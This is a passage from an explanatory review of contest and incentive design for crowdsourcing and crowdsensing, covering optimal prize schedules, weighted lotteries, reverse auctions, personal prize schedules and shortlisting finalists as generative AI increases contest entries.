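The first term covers her effort. The second is the profit the sponsor has to leave her so that she doesn't gain by imitating someone less skilled.

If the sponsor induces more work at skill t, it must therefore pay more to everyone above t as well, who make up a fraction 1 − F(t) of the contestants. The average payment to a contestant is the average over all skills of

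b²/v + (b²/v²)·(1 − F(v))/f(v).

With skills uniform between 0 and 1, this expression simplifies to b²/v². A contestant with skill v then adds b − λb²/v² to the sponsor's expected profit, and this is largest when

b(v) = v²/(2λ).

At that level, a contestant with skill v adds v²/(4λ) to the sponsor's expected profit. This averages 1/(12λ) across skills, so the expected profit from n contestants is n/(12λ). Their expected total contribution is n/(6λ), and the sponsor expects to spend half of that on the prize.

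To find the prize, put this contribution back into the formula for T(v), which gives v³/(3λ²). Dividing by the chance of winning, vⁿ⁻¹, leaves v⁴⁻ⁿ/(3λ²). A contestant who contributes b has a skill of √(2λb), so the schedule is

Z(b) = (2λb)^(2 − n/2) / (3λ²).

*Optimal Prizes for All-Pay Contests in Heterogeneous Crowdsourcing* gives the same formulas for this setting, as a special case of schedules that differ from person to person.

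### Comparison with the best fixed prize

In that paper, the rival to the schedule is a fixed prize of 1, whose profit can never exceed 2 − λ however many people compete. This is a weak rival, because a sponsor who cares little about money should offer more than 1. With a fixed prize P, total contributions are 2√(n(n−1)P)/(n+2). Subtracting λP and choosing the best P gives a profit of

n(n−1)/((n+2)²λ).

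If λ is 0.1 and there are ten contestants, the sponsor earns 1.48 with a prize of 1, 6.25 with the best fixed prize and 8.33 with the schedule. About 70 percent of the schedule's advantage over a prize of 1 therefore comes from offering more money.

The table compares the schedule with the best fixed prize. The profits are multiplied by λ, so they hold for any value of λ.

| Contestants | Effect on the prize if the winner contributes twice as much | Profit × λ, schedule | Profit × λ, best fixed prize |
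|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Doubles | 0.167 | 0.125 |
| 4 | None | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 10 | Falls to one eighth | 0.833 | 0.625 |
| 100 | Falls to one 281-trillionth | 8.333 | 0.952 |

With two contestants, the schedule pays a larger prize for a better contribution, so skilled contestants keep working after they have probably done enough to win. If λ is 1, the most skilled contestant contributes 0.5 under the schedule and 0.25 under the best fixed prize. A contestant with skill 0.3 contributes less under the schedule, 0.045 instead of 0.075.

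With four contestants, the best schedule is a fixed prize.

### Why the prize falls in a large field

With more than four contestants, the schedule gives a winner a smaller prize for a larger contribution. The sponsor wants people of middling skill to contribute, but they rarely win in a large field, so only a very large prize can make their work worthwhile.

With ten contestants and λ = 1, a contestant with skill 0.5 wins one time in 512. To get a contribution of 0.125 from her, the sponsor has to promise her a prize of 21.3 if she wins. A winner with skill 1 contributes 0.5 and gets 0.333. Under the best fixed prize, the contestant with skill 0.5 would contribute only 0.023 and the one with skill 1 would contribute 0.75. The prize schedule therefore raises the total by getting more from contestants of middling skill, although the strongest contribute less than they would under the fixed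 prize.

Luo, Das and colleagues note in an appendix to *Incentive Mechanism Design for Crowdsourcing* that the prize could go to infinity. This happens as the winning contribution approaches zero. The average payout in this example is 0.833, but about one contest in 1,000 would cost the sponsor more than 25 times as much. The schedule also invites collusion, because ten residents who agreed to record almost nothing could share a very large prize.

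A sponsor with many contestants can earn the same expected profit much more simply by dividing them at random into groups of four and offering each group a fixed prize of 1/(3λ²). Each contestant then contributes v²/(2λ), as under the schedule. A city with 100 volunteers would run 25 small contests. Zhang's rank prizes, which keep competition at the level of a four-person contest, also match the schedule if the sponsor chooses the total prize money well. In this example, a prize that varies with the winner's contribution is therefore useful only when there are two or three contestants.

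### What happens under a budget limit

Profit grows in proportion to the number of contestants, n, because the sponsor keeps spending more. The expected payout is n/(12λ²), so 100 contestants cost 25 times as much as four.

Suppose λ is 1 and the sponsor has 1/3 to spend, which is enough for the ideal contest among four people. If a single winner gets all the money, total contributions cannot exceed 1.155 for any number of contestants or any prize schedule. A contestant with skill v can expect to win at most vⁿ⁻¹/3, so she will not put in more effort than that.

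The same budget brings in a larger total contribution when it is split among several winners. With 100 contestants in 25 groups, each group's prize is 1/75, and the total contribution reaches 3.33. The sponsor's profit is 3.0, compared with 8.33 without a budget limit. With the limit, quadrupling the number of contestants only doubles the total contribution, because each contestant competes for a smaller prize.

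### Risk aversion and an unknown number of contestants

Luo's mechanism takes into account that few people know how many others are recording noise in their city, and that many would dislike working for a small chance of a large prize.

When the number of contestants is uncertain, the chance of winning is an average over the possible numbers, and the rest of the derivation is much the same. Suppose the field is equally likely to have two contestants or ten. A contestant should put the chance that she is in the larger field at five in six, because it contains five times as many people. In the uniform example, the best prize then rises with the winner's contribution to 0.76/λ² at about half the maximum contribution, and falls to 0.33/λ² at the maximum. The prize has an upper limit here because a weak contestant has a reasonable chance of winning when the field is small.

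Risk aversion is harder to handle. Luo, Das and colleagues write a contestant's utility as the money she gains plus a correction for her dislike of risk. They solve the contest for risk-neutral people first and then adjust the solution. This method, called perturbation analysis, works only if the correction is small. Under that condition, they prove that everyone who contributes still expects to gain.

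With many contestants, even mild risk aversion can matter a good deal. Someone whose utility is money raised to the power 0.9 would accept a certain $46 in place of a 50 percent chance of $100, but she would value a one-in-512 chance of a prize at only half its expected value. The schedule for ten contestants relies on such small chances to motivate people of middling skill.

Luo reports that the mechanism earns more profit than the best fixed prize. The 2016 version compares it with standard and optimized mechanisms, and Luo reports that the contestants are better off too. For risk-neutral contestants, the uniform example suggests that both gains depend heavily on the number of contestants. With ten contestants, the sponsor's profit rises by a third over the best fixed prize, and the contestants' combined profit more than triples, from 0.063 to 0.208 if λ is 1. With two, the sponsor's profit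 also rises by a third, but the contestants' combined profit falls from 0.063 to 0.042.

### Contestants who arrive one at a time

Sun and Ma (2013), in *Behavior-Based Online Incentive Mechanism for Crowd Sensing with Budget Constraints*, assume that the sponsor has a fixed budget and a deadline. People arrive in random order, and the sponsor must decide whether to reward each one without knowing who will come later.

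The sponsor values coverage rather than the sum of the drivers' contributions. It divides the roads in an area into points and counts each point once. If the first driver covers 60 points and the second covers 50, including 40 that the first already covered, the second driver's data adds only 10 points.

The sponsor releases its budget in stages. It makes half the money available by the time it expects half the people to have arrived, a quarter by the time it expects a quarter, and so on. At each stage, it uses the submissions so far to set a threshold for how much new coverage a person must provide to earn a prize. Earlier methods for such problems rejected the first arrivals and used them only to learn what to expect, which gave nobody a reason to arrive early. Sun and Ma begin with a low threshold, so that early arrivals can win too.

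This design protects the sponsor from the runaway payouts of Luo's schedule and discourages duplicate data. Its weakness is that people see earlier submissions before deciding how much to contribute, which reduced both the total contribution and the best entry in Segev and Sela's sequential contests. *Collection-behavior based Multi-parameter Posted Pricing Mechanism for Crowd Sensing* (Sun, 2013) derives contributions for people who arrive in sequence by assuming that the probability of a skill below x is x raised to some power less than 1. This assumption excludes uniformly distributed skills, for which two contestants in sequence would both contribute nothing.

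Sun's mechanism is for continuous sensing, where the sponsor cannot repeatedly stop to collect bids. It combines all-pay contests with posted prices, which people can take or leave, and divides the work among several contests. Sun also assumes that people tend to avoid crowded options. If 70 percent of drivers are covering one of two districts, a driver who cares only about avoiding crowds picks the other district 70 percent of the time. Better coverage depends partly on this tendency, which real drivers may not have. Both mechanisms outperformed existing ones in simulations, but neither paper tested its mechanism on people.

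### Awarding the prize by weighted lottery

In an all-pay contest, someone who expects a stronger rival may not take part. *Crowdsourcing with Tullock Contests* (Luo, Kanhere and colleagues, 2015) proposes a weighted lottery for sponsors who need many participants. In its simplest form, each unit of contribution is a lottery ticket. If three people submit 50, 30 and 20 readings, their chances of winning are 50, 30 and 20 percent. The general form raises each contribution to a power r before calculating the chances. With r = 2, they become 66, 24 and 11 percent, and as r grows the contest approaches an all-pay auction.

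The earlier example, with known skills of 10, 5 and 4.5 and linear costs, shows the trade-off. The weakest contestant stays out of the all-pay auction, but all three take part in a simple lottery because even a small contribution has some chance of winning.

| Rule for skills 10, 5 and 4.5 | Number who take part | Expected total | Expected best entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest contribution wins | At most 2 | 3.75 | 2.92 |
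| Weighted lottery, r = 1 | 3 | 3.83 | 2.36 |

The lottery produces a slightly larger total here, but not always. Two contestants with a known skill of 1 contribute an average total of 1 in the all-pay auction and only 0.5 in the lottery. Luo and colleagues likewise find no general answer to which contest brings in more. They recommend lotteries for sponsors who need wide geographic coverage or a varied group of participants, and all-pay auctions for sponsors who want the best possible entry.

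They also let the lottery's prize depend on the winner's contribution. In their tests, this raised the sponsor's profit by 250 percent and the contestants' combined profit by 830 percent, compared with the best fixed-prize lottery. Both contests in this comparison are lotteries, so the figures do not show that a lottery is better than an all-pay contest.

In theory, if the sponsor can choose any prize schedule and contestants are risk-neutral, the sponsor earns the same profit from either kind of contest. Both can give each contestant the expected payment T(v), which alone determines her contribution. But the lottery's prizes are far more sensible. In the example with ten contestants and λ = 1, a contestant with skill 0.5 wins the lottery about 8 percent of the time, so a prize of about 0.5 is enough to motivate her, instead of 21.3. A winner with skill 1 gets about 1.3. In the lottery, the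 prize rises with the winner's contribution even with many contestants, and nobody can win a huge prize by contributing almost nothing.

### Reverse auctions and contracts

Most research on paying for sensor data has used reverse auctions. *The Accuracy-Privacy Tradeoff of Mobile Crowdsensing* (2017) reviews payment schemes and emphasizes these auctions because they suit tasks with many users and are already common.

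Suppose four drivers ask for $3, $4, $6 and $9 to carry a sensor, and the platform needs two. If it pays the two cheapest what they asked for, each has a reason to ask for more than the job costs her. If it instead pays both $6, the lowest rejected price, nobody gains by exaggerating, just as in a second-price auction. Shah-Mansouri and Wong, in *Profit Maximization in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, designed an auction that maximizes the platform's profit while still giving participants no reason to exaggerate their costs.

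Reverse auctions also lose participants over time, because people with high costs keep losing and leave. Those who remain can then raise their prices. Luo and colleagues describe a remedy that gives people credit for each consecutive loss. With a credit of $1 per loss, a driver who asks for $6 after three losses competes as if she had asked for $3, but still receives $6 if she wins. The sponsor pays more in that round to keep enough bidders for later ones.

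A more recent design, *DRAM* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2025), auctions the work twice. Organizations that need data take bids from companies that run for-hire vehicles, and each company then takes bids from its own vehicles. The design uses digital twins, which are real-time simulations of the vehicles, and gives weight to spreading measurements evenly across a region. An all-pay contest that adds up contributions gives drivers no particular reason to visit neglected areas. On a real dataset, DRAM reduced the average overhead of the organizations requesting data by about 4 to 25 percent compared with a baseline method, and it improved the balance between areas by up to 55 percent.

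Luo and colleagues also list contracts among the promising approaches to crowdsensing. The sponsor announces a payment for each level of contribution, and everyone who delivers gets paid, regardless of what others do. In the uniform example, the payment for a contribution b should be (2λb)^(3/2)/(3λ²), the same amount that the prize schedule was designed to pay in expectation. Contestants would still contribute v²/(2λ) and the sponsor would still earn n/(12λ), but a volunteer who recorded a few hours of noise would receive a small, certain sum instead of a tiny chance of a very large one. Risk-averse people would probably prefer this, and the sponsor would no longer have to guess how many people will take part. But the sponsor would have to check every contribution and make many small payments, which for a task lasting a minute might cost more than the data is worth.

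## Crowdsensing with a separate prize schedule for each contributor

After a few months of noise mapping, a city may know that one volunteer usually records for hours and another often records nothing. Luo's schedule does not use this information because it is based on the assumption that everyone's skill comes from the same distribution. *Optimal Prizes for All-Pay Contests in Heterogeneous Crowdsourcing* drops that assumption and gives each contestant a separate prize schedule. Luo, Kanhere and colleagues (2016) extend the design and compare it with more alternatives in *Incentive Mechanism Design for Heterogeneous Crowdsourcing Using All-Pay Contests*.

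The sponsor announces the list of schedules, called a prize tuple, before anyone starts work. The highest contribution still wins, and the winner's own schedule determines the prize. As before, the sponsor wants to maximize total contribution minus λ times the prize.

### How the platform sets each schedule

Contestant i draws her skill v from her own distribution Fᵢ, with density fᵢ, and a contribution of b again costs her b²/v. The sponsor pays an average of b²/v + (b²/v²)·(1 − Fᵢ(v))/fᵢ(v) to get b from her. This is the same formula as under a single schedule, with Fᵢ in place of the common distribution.

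The sponsor's expected profit is a sum with one term per contestant, and each term contains only that contestant's contribution and distribution. The sponsor can therefore choose each contribution separately. The best choice is

bᵢ(v) = v² / (2λ·[v + (1 − Fᵢ(v))/fᵢ(v)]).

The average payment she needs, Tᵢ(v), follows from this contribution by the same formula as for equal contestants. Her prize is again that payment divided by her chance of winning:

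Zᵢ(b) = Tᵢ(v) / qᵢ(b).

Here v is the skill at which she contributes b. Her chance of winning, qᵢ(b), is the product of each rival's probability of contributing less than b. This chance is the only part of the schedule that depends on her rivals.

A contributor's expected prize is the prize multiplied by her chance of winning, so qᵢ(b) cancels out. Her best contribution therefore depends only on her own skill and schedule of average payments. *Optimal Prizes* calls this strategy autonomy. This property gives an exact solution for any number of unequal contestants, whereas a fixed prize has no general solution for three or more unequal contestants.

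The paper also presents autonomy as a way to save computing time and battery power, because a contestant's phone no longer has to account for every rival in its calculations. The platform has to do this instead, and it needs every contestant's distribution to calculate the schedules. Each contestant also has to agree with the platform about her chance of winning.

### A strong and a weak contestant

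The paper's example uses the earlier mixed contest, in which the strong contestant's skill is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The weak contestant has no skill half the time, and otherwise her skill is drawn from the same distribution.

For both of them, the term in square brackets equals 1 at every positive skill, so both contribute v²/(2λ). Their average payment is also the same, v³/(3λ²). Their chances of winning differ, because the strong contestant often faces a rival who contributes nothing. Dividing by those chances, and writing s for √(2λb), gives the two schedules:

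Strong: Z₁(b) = 2s³ / (3λ²(s + 1))

Weak: Z₂(b) = 2b / (3λ)

The table shows the results when λ is 1.

| Skill | Contribution of either | Strong contestant's prize | Her chance of winning | Weak contestant's prize | Her chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.031 | 0.008 | 62.5% | 0.021 | 25% |
| 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.056 | 75% | 0.083 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 0.281 | 0.161 | 87.5% | 0.188 | 75% |
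| 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 100% | 0.333 | 100% |

The strong contestant adds 1/(12λ) to the sponsor's expected profit. The weak contestant adds half as much, because her skill is zero with probability 1/2. The total is 1/(8λ).

The strong contestant does not hold back, mainly because her pay rises with her contribution. The weak contestant's larger prizes only make up for her lower chance of winning. According to the paper, those larger prizes stop the strong contestant from holding back by making the weak one a credible threat. But the sponsor could get the same contributions and profit without any competition, by offering both of them the contract for equal contestants, a single price list that pays for every contribution, whether or not it is the highest.

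The example also shows that a contestant's contribution is independent of her rivals only while she and the platform hold the same beliefs about them. Suppose a strong contestant with skill 0.5 has a schedule that assumes a weak rival, but she knows that the rival has improved and is as strong as she is. If the rival follows the usual rule, her best contribution falls from 0.125 to 0.035.

### How much the sponsor gains

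At λ = 0.1, the sponsor earns a profit of 1.25 with personal schedules. The paper reports that this is about 315 percent more than the sponsor would earn from the same two contestants competing for a fixed prize of 1. It is also about 105 percent more than from two strong contestants competing for that fixed prize, and about 730 percent more than from two weak ones.

These comparisons favor the schedules because they pay out 12.5 on average. With quadratic costs, a fixed prize of P produces √P times as much work as a prize of 1. The mixed pair's expected total is therefore 0.396√P, and the best choice of P gives a profit of 0.039/λ. The schedules earn 1/(8λ), about 3.2 times as much for any λ. The best fixed prize for two strong contestants also earns exactly 1/(8λ), so the schedules' advantage over that pair disappears.

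Adding a minimum standard closes most of the remaining gap, because it limits how far the strong contestant can hold back. At λ = 0.1, the sponsor does best with a prize of about 15 and a minimum contribution of about 2.2. At least one contestant meets the standard about two thirds of the time.

| Rule for the mixed pair, λ = 0.1 | Expected total | Average payout | Sponsor's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
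| Fixed prize of 1 | 0.396 | 1.00 | 0.296 |
| Best fixed prize | 0.784 | 3.92 | 0.392 |
| Best fixed prize with a minimum standard | 1.970 | 9.85 | 0.985 |
| Personal schedules | 2.500 | 12.50 | 1.250 |

The schedules earn 27 percent more profit than the fixed prize with a standard. That is still a worthwhile gain if the model is right, but the sponsor could get almost four fifths of the profit by using the same fixed prize and standard for everyone.

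All these figures, including the paper's own, are calculations from the model. The paper reports no trial with real contributors, who might not understand the schedules or trust the platform's estimates.

### Estimating skill from past contributions

*Optimal Prizes* suggests that the sponsor estimate each contestant's distribution from past contributions or, in a small community, from what people know about each other. The sponsor would then publish the estimates on a website or in an app. In their tutorial, Kanhere and Luo list knowledge of the field as another possible source. Publishing the estimates would reveal how able the sponsor thinks each volunteer is, which some volunteers would surely dislike.

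A contestant who knows that her past work determines her prize schedule may have a reason to look weak. She would gain nothing by doing so in the paper's example, because both contestants receive the same average payment for the same contribution. But the equal payments are a coincidence of the example's two distributions, and the paper warns against generalizing from them.

If the platform instead thinks a contestant's skill is distributed like the better of two uniform draws, it considers high skill more likely. Leaving profit to highly skilled people then costs it more, so it offers her less generous terms. With a skill of 0.8 and λ equal to 1, her expected profit is 0.032, compared with 0.043 if the platform thinks her skill is uniformly distributed.

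To keep the better terms, she might have to contribute like someone with skill 0.6 for one round. That would lower her expected profit by 0.011, but the better terms would then raise it by about 0.011 in each later round, so she would roughly recover the loss in the next round. The theorem doesn't cover this because it treats each contest as a single event.

In their 2017 tutorial, Luo and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in repeated reverse auctions, where people could ask for too little at first to drive out rivals and then raise their prices. They reply that workers are generally short-sighted. That may be true of someone who records noise for pocket money, but it is less convincing for people who do such work every day. In *Two-Stage Auction Mechanism for Long-Term Participation in Crowdsourcing*, Mak and Lam (2022) consider auctions for small tasks such as image labelling and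 voice recording, where workers may instead misreport how much work they are willing to do.

Contributors' skills may also be correlated. If heavy rain keeps most volunteers indoors, anyone who goes out is more likely to win than we would calculate by multiplying separate probabilities, so the schedule would pay her too much on average. Luo and colleagues list correlated skills among the unsolved problems in incentive design.

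### Extra accounts

A contributor with a poor record could open a new account to get a fresh estimate. A more serious problem is that she could register a second account and never use it.

In the example with λ = 1, suppose the strong contestant has skill 0.5 and controls an unused account that the platform treats as another strong contestant. The platform calculates that her chance of winning has halved, so it doubles her prize for a contribution of 0.125, from 0.056 to 0.111. Her actual chance is still 75 percent, so her expected profit rises from 0.010 to 0.052. The unused account also raises her real rival's prizes, so the sponsor overpays both contestants.

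The platform could check identities or require a deposit, but either would discourage people from joining a task that takes a minute. The single price list avoids the problem because payments do not depend on the number of rivals. Splitting work between accounts would also reduce a contestant's pay, since larger contributions earn more per unit. Work split equally between two accounts would earn 71 percent as much as the same work from one account.

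### Unequal pay for equal work

In the example, two volunteers who each contribute 0.125 and win in different rounds could find that one received 50 percent more than the other. The paper calls the weak contestant's extra reward slight, which is true in absolute terms, but for very small contributions her prize is many times larger than the strong contestant's. The platform could explain that both earn the same on average, but this may not satisfy someone who won the smaller prize.

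In other cases, even the average payments differ. A contestant whom the platform models as the better of two uniform draws expects to be paid 0.035 for a contribution of 0.125, while one modeled as a single uniform draw expects 0.042. Under the formula, the first contestant earns 15 percent less on average for the same contribution because her record is better. This fits poorly with the paper's advice to concentrate on motivating stronger contestants.

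A sponsor that must treat everyone alike, for legal or practical reasons, cannot use personal schedules. The natural substitute would be a common price list. The sponsor would lose some profit whenever different distributions make different average payments optimal, but it would not penalize people for a good record.

### Measuring contributions

*Optimal Prizes* proposes measuring a contribution by time, amount of data or sampling rate. Either the contestant's phone or the platform would keep count and show her the running total so she could decide when to stop. Letting the phone keep count is risky because the contestant controls it and benefits from a higher count. Under a fixed prize, exaggeration only improves her chance of winning, but under these schedules it also raises the prize. A weak contestant who overstates her contribution by 10 percent receives a 10 percent larger prize if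 she wins.

The platform also has to judge the quality of the data. Kanhere and Luo describe a test in which eight phones measured noise in a university library, some with their microphones exposed and others in people's pockets. A simple average of the readings had an error of about 11.3 decibels. The researchers gave each phone a reputation score, which fell quickly when its readings differed from the group's and recovered slowly. Giving less weight to phones with low scores, and ignoring the worst, cut the error to 0.3 decibels.

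In a harder test, people moved the phones every minute and two phones submitted falsified readings. The same method reduced the error from 8.2 to 2.1 decibels. The method compares several phones in the same place, so it offers little help on streets with only one volunteer, and a city that wants broad coverage will have many of these.

### If only the best reading matters

Suppose the platform wants one clear photograph of a damaged bridge instead of as much data as possible. Only the winning contribution then has value. According to *Optimal Prizes*, the analysis for this objective closely follows the one for total contributions. The same method applies, but strategy autonomy no longer holds.

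An extra unit of work from contestant i now benefits the sponsor only with probability qᵢ, her chance of winning. The best contribution becomes

bᵢ(v) = qᵢ·v² / (2λ·[v + (1 − Fᵢ(v))/fᵢ(v)]).

The platform must solve these equations for all contestants together, because each one's chance of winning depends on what the others contribute. In the mixed pair with λ = 1, at skill 0.5, the strong contestant should contribute 0.103 and the weak one 0.042. Both would contribute 0.125 if the sponsor valued the total. The weak contestant's work would now win only a third of the time, so the sponsor has less reason to pay for it. The sponsor earns about 0.090 with the new schedules, compared with 0.083 if it kept the old ones or dealt only with the strong contestant.

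These schedules require the platform to measure quality, which is harder for a photograph than for hours of recording. *Discrimination in a model of contests with incomplete information about ability* (Pérez-Castrillo and Wettstein, 2016) considers a sponsor who can tell which entry is best but cannot prove how good it is. The sponsor can still promise each contestant a different fixed prize. Quality in the model is the sum of ability and effort, so an able contestant can submit good work without trying. If two contestants have abilities uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the cost of effort equals the amount of effort, neither makes any effort for a common prize of 1 or less.

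Pérez-Castrillo and Wettstein show that offering two identical contestants different prizes increases the sponsor's profit when high ability is more common than low ability, very few people have almost no ability, and the sponsor places a high value on quality. The contestant offered the larger prize makes no effort if her ability is below a certain level and a substantial effort if it is above that level. This conclusion depends on the kind of contest. They report that Fu and colleagues found that, in research races similar to Tullock contests, a sponsor seeking the best innovation should offer everyone the same prize.

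## Shortlisting when AI tools make entry cheap

The average contest on Freelancer, an online marketplace for freelance work, attracted 340 entries in the second quarter of 2024 (Freelancer, 2024) and 722 a year later (Freelancer, 2025). The company told investors that the average reached 761 in the last quarter of 2025, 51 percent more than a year earlier (Freelancer, 2026).

In *When Everyone Can Submit*, Liu and colleagues link this kind of growth to generative AI, which lets people produce code, designs and text quickly. Their plots show that participation in Freelancer's contests and in Kaggle's Playground Series, a set of practice contests, rose sharply after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

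The timing is consistent with AI causing the increase, but it doesn't show that it did. By mid-2024, ChatGPT had been available for a year and a half, and entries per contest had grown by only 25 percent over the previous year. They doubled in the year after that, perhaps because the tools had improved. Freelancer was also signing up more new users by then, and the average project was worth 36 percent more, which may have attracted people regardless of AI.

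Fewer contests could also raise the average number of entries per contest. According to Edison Group's *Freelancer — Stable performance in Q3*, new projects fell 16 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2025, while entries per contest more than doubled to 846. If the number of contests had also fallen by 16 percent and total entries had stayed the same, the average would have risen by only 19 percent.

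These figures count entries rather than designers. Designers in the logo contests Gross sampled submitted about three designs each, so AI may have led each one to submit more without attracting more designers.

Freelancer's chief executive, Matt Barrie, presents the increase as a sign of "a healthy, deepening marketplace," but sponsors who have to judge the entries may welcome it less. In the uniform model, going from 340 to 761 contestants more than doubles the number of entries to read but raises the expected best entry only from 0.4985 to 0.4993.

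### What an announced cut-off tells the finalists

In Liu and colleagues' model, the sponsor ranks all n registrants by skill, using past ratings or other records, and admits the top m as finalists. It then announces the cut-off, y, which is the skill of the best person it excluded. The finalists compete as in the basic all-pay auction, and nobody else does any work. Kaggle's organizers could run such a contest because they can look up every registrant's rating, while contestants see only how many people have registered.

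Before the announcement, each rival's skill is a draw from F. Afterward, a finalist knows that every remaining rival has a skill above y, and nothing more. The probability that a given rival's skill is below t becomes

P(t) = (F(t) − F(y)) / (1 − F(y)).

This belief is the same for every finalist, whatever her own skill. The equilibrium is therefore the basic one, with m in place of n and P in place of F. Under winner-take-all and linear cost,

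b(v) = ∫ t dP(t)ᵐ⁻¹, taken from y to v.

Suppose ten people register, with skills uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the sponsor admits two, with a skill cut-off of 0.7. A finalist with skill 0.9 believes she has a 2/3 chance of being better than her rival. In an open contest, she would have a 0.9 chance of being better than any one rival, but she would have to beat all nine. The shortlist therefore raises her chance of winning from 39 to 67 percent.

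With two finalists and uniformly distributed skills, the formula simplifies to (v² − y²)/(2(1 − y)). The table compares the resulting contributions with those in an open contest.

| Skill v | Open contest of ten | Two finalists, cut-off 0.5 | Two finalists, cut-off 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.051 | 0.313 | 0.121 |
| 0.80 | 0.097 | 0.390 | 0.250 |
| 0.90 | 0.314 | 0.560 | 0.533 |
| 1.00 | 0.900 | 0.750 | 0.850 |

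With a cut-off of 0.7, finalists with skill between about 0.71 and 0.99 work harder than they would in the open contest. A higher cut-off discourages weaker finalists, who learn that their rival is probably better, and pushes the very strongest to do more. Someone whose skill barely exceeds the cut-off contributes almost nothing, because she will almost certainly lose. A minimum standard, by contrast, requires even the weakest entrant to deliver a certain quality.

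### Two finalists for the best entry, any number for the total

Liu and colleagues prove that when costs are linear, the sponsor should give all the prize money to the winner. This holds for either of the sponsor's two objectives and for any number of finalists.

The expected total does not depend on the number of finalists. By revenue equivalence, it equals the expected skill of the second most skilled finalist, who is also the second most skilled registrant and reaches the final whether the sponsor admits two people or 50.

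The number does matter for the best entry. The table applies their formula for uniform skills.

| Registrants | Best entry, 2 finalists | 3 finalists | 5 finalists | Everyone competes | Gain from 2 finalists | Total in every case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.458 | 0.422 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 15% | 0.667 |
| 10 | 0.553 | 0.503 | 0.471 | 0.450 | 23% | 0.818 |
| 100 | 0.654 | 0.589 | 0.546 | 0.495 | 32% | 0.980 |
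| 1,000 | 0.665 | 0.599 | 0.555 | 0.500 | 33% | 0.998 |

According to the paper's abstract, shortlisting multiplies the best entry by 4/3. The abstract omits that the theorem gives this factor only as a limit when the number of registrants grows without bound. With ten registrants, the gain is still well below a third.

With a very large number of registrants, even the third best has a skill close to 1, so the two finalists are almost equal and know it. The final therefore approaches a contest between two people with a known skill of 1, in which the better entry averages 2/3. With m finalists, the best entry averages m/(2m − 1), which is 0.6 for three and approaches 1/2 as m grows. An open contest also gives 1/2, the lowest value possible when the total is 1, because the best entry is always worth at least half the total. In the limit, the best entry from a two-person final is therefore worth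 4/3 as much, on average, as the best entry from an open contest.

This gain is larger than the 1 percent improvement in the best entry that Chawla and colleagues found for their best minimum standard with ten contestants. The two results are compatible because theirs covers only rules that depend on the submitted work, while a shortlist also uses what the sponsor knows about people before they start.

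Two finalists are always best when skills are uniformly distributed, but not for every distribution. In Liu and colleagues' counterexample, 99 percent of people have a skill below 0.05 and the rest are mostly close to 1. With a moderate number of registrants, the best entry is then better with three or four finalists than with two. If the sponsor admits only two, the person just below the cut-off is sometimes highly skilled. In that case the finalists learn from the announcement that they are both strong, and Liu and colleagues argue that this certainty lets the better one put in less effort.

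Their equilibrium formula covers convex costs, but they leave that case to future work. If costs are quadratic and the field is very large, cutting the field to two finalists raises the best entry from 0.67 to 0.80 but lowers the total from 2 to 1.33. So if each extra hour of recording is more burdensome than the last, a city that wants as many noise readings as possible should not use a shortlist.

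### When the sponsor misjudges skill

A sponsor never knows exactly how skilled people are. Liu and colleagues simulated this by giving each registrant a rating that was 60 percent true skill and 40 percent random noise, drawn from the same distribution as skill, so the sponsor could exclude the best person by mistake. For all three skill distributions they tried, the best entry from two finalists was still better than the best entry from an open contest, and almost as good as with perfect ratings.

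This is encouraging, but ratings of that kind have a correlation of 0.83 with true skill, which seems optimistic for a platform full of newcomers. If the ratings were worthless, the sponsor would be picking two people at random. With ten registrants and uniformly distributed skills, the expected best entry would fall from 0.45 to 0.25. AI tools could also make old ratings less informative, since someone who designed poor logos by hand may be good at directing an image generator.

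Shortlisting also has a drawback when success depends partly on luck, as in logo design. In Terwiesch and Xu's model, a large field can be worthwhile for such projects because it brings variety, which is lost with a shortlist. Shortlisting makes more sense for a programming task with a clear measure of quality.

Shortlists also make it hard for newcomers to build a record. If only two of 100 registrants may compete, anyone underrated among the other 98 has no chance to show it. A platform could reserve some contests for people without a history, but the model cannot account for this because it covers only one contest.

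### Shortlists without an announced cut-off

Two earlier papers study sponsors who tell finalists only that they have been admitted, and the papers disagree about how many to admit. *Restricting Entries to All-Pay Contests* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2022) finds that every contestant works hardest when the sponsor admits everyone. *Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) finds that admitting two finalists is best, and that the resulting improvement in the best entry grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of registrants.

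The papers differ on the probability a finalist should assign to the other finalist being better. Suppose three people register with skills drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the two most skilled are admitted, and one finalist has a skill of 1/2. Each of the other two registrants is equally likely to be better or worse than she is, which gives four equally likely cases. Her admission rules out the case in which both are better. The other finalist is better in two of the remaining three cases, so the probability is 2/3. Sun and colleagues' formula gives 80 percent because it doesn't fully count her admission as evidence that her rivals are weak.

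The 2025 paper gets these beliefs right, but its formula for contributions does not describe an equilibrium. With ten registrants, two finalists and uniform skills, a finalist with skill 1 would contribute 1.66 to win a prize worth only 1 to her, so she would do better to contribute nothing. The gain from a shortlist also cannot grow with the logarithm of n here. No sensible contestant would contribute more than 1, and a large open contest already produces a best entry of about 1/2, so a shortlist could at most double it.

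In their 2026 paper, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that both earlier models often cannot guarantee that an equilibrium exists, because a finalist's own skill affects what she believes about her rivals. If she is weak and still got in, the field was probably weak. Announcing the cut-off removes this problem because every finalist then has the same information about her rivals.

### Knock-out rounds

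A sponsor who has no ratings of the contestants can shortlist them through a preliminary round. *Contest Architecture* (Moldovanu and Sela, 2004) studies a contest in which the sponsor splits people at random into equal divisions, and the winner of each division goes on to a final. Finalists know that their rivals have each won a division but do not see the winning work. The winner of the final receives all the prize money.

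Under linear cost, knock-out rounds produce the same expected total as one open contest. Revenue equivalence applies because the most skilled person still wins, even though the second most skilled may lose to her in the first round. With enough contestants, knock-out rounds raise the best entry, and two divisions are better than any larger number. The limit is again 2/3, because winning a very large division shows that a finalist's skill is close to the maximum.

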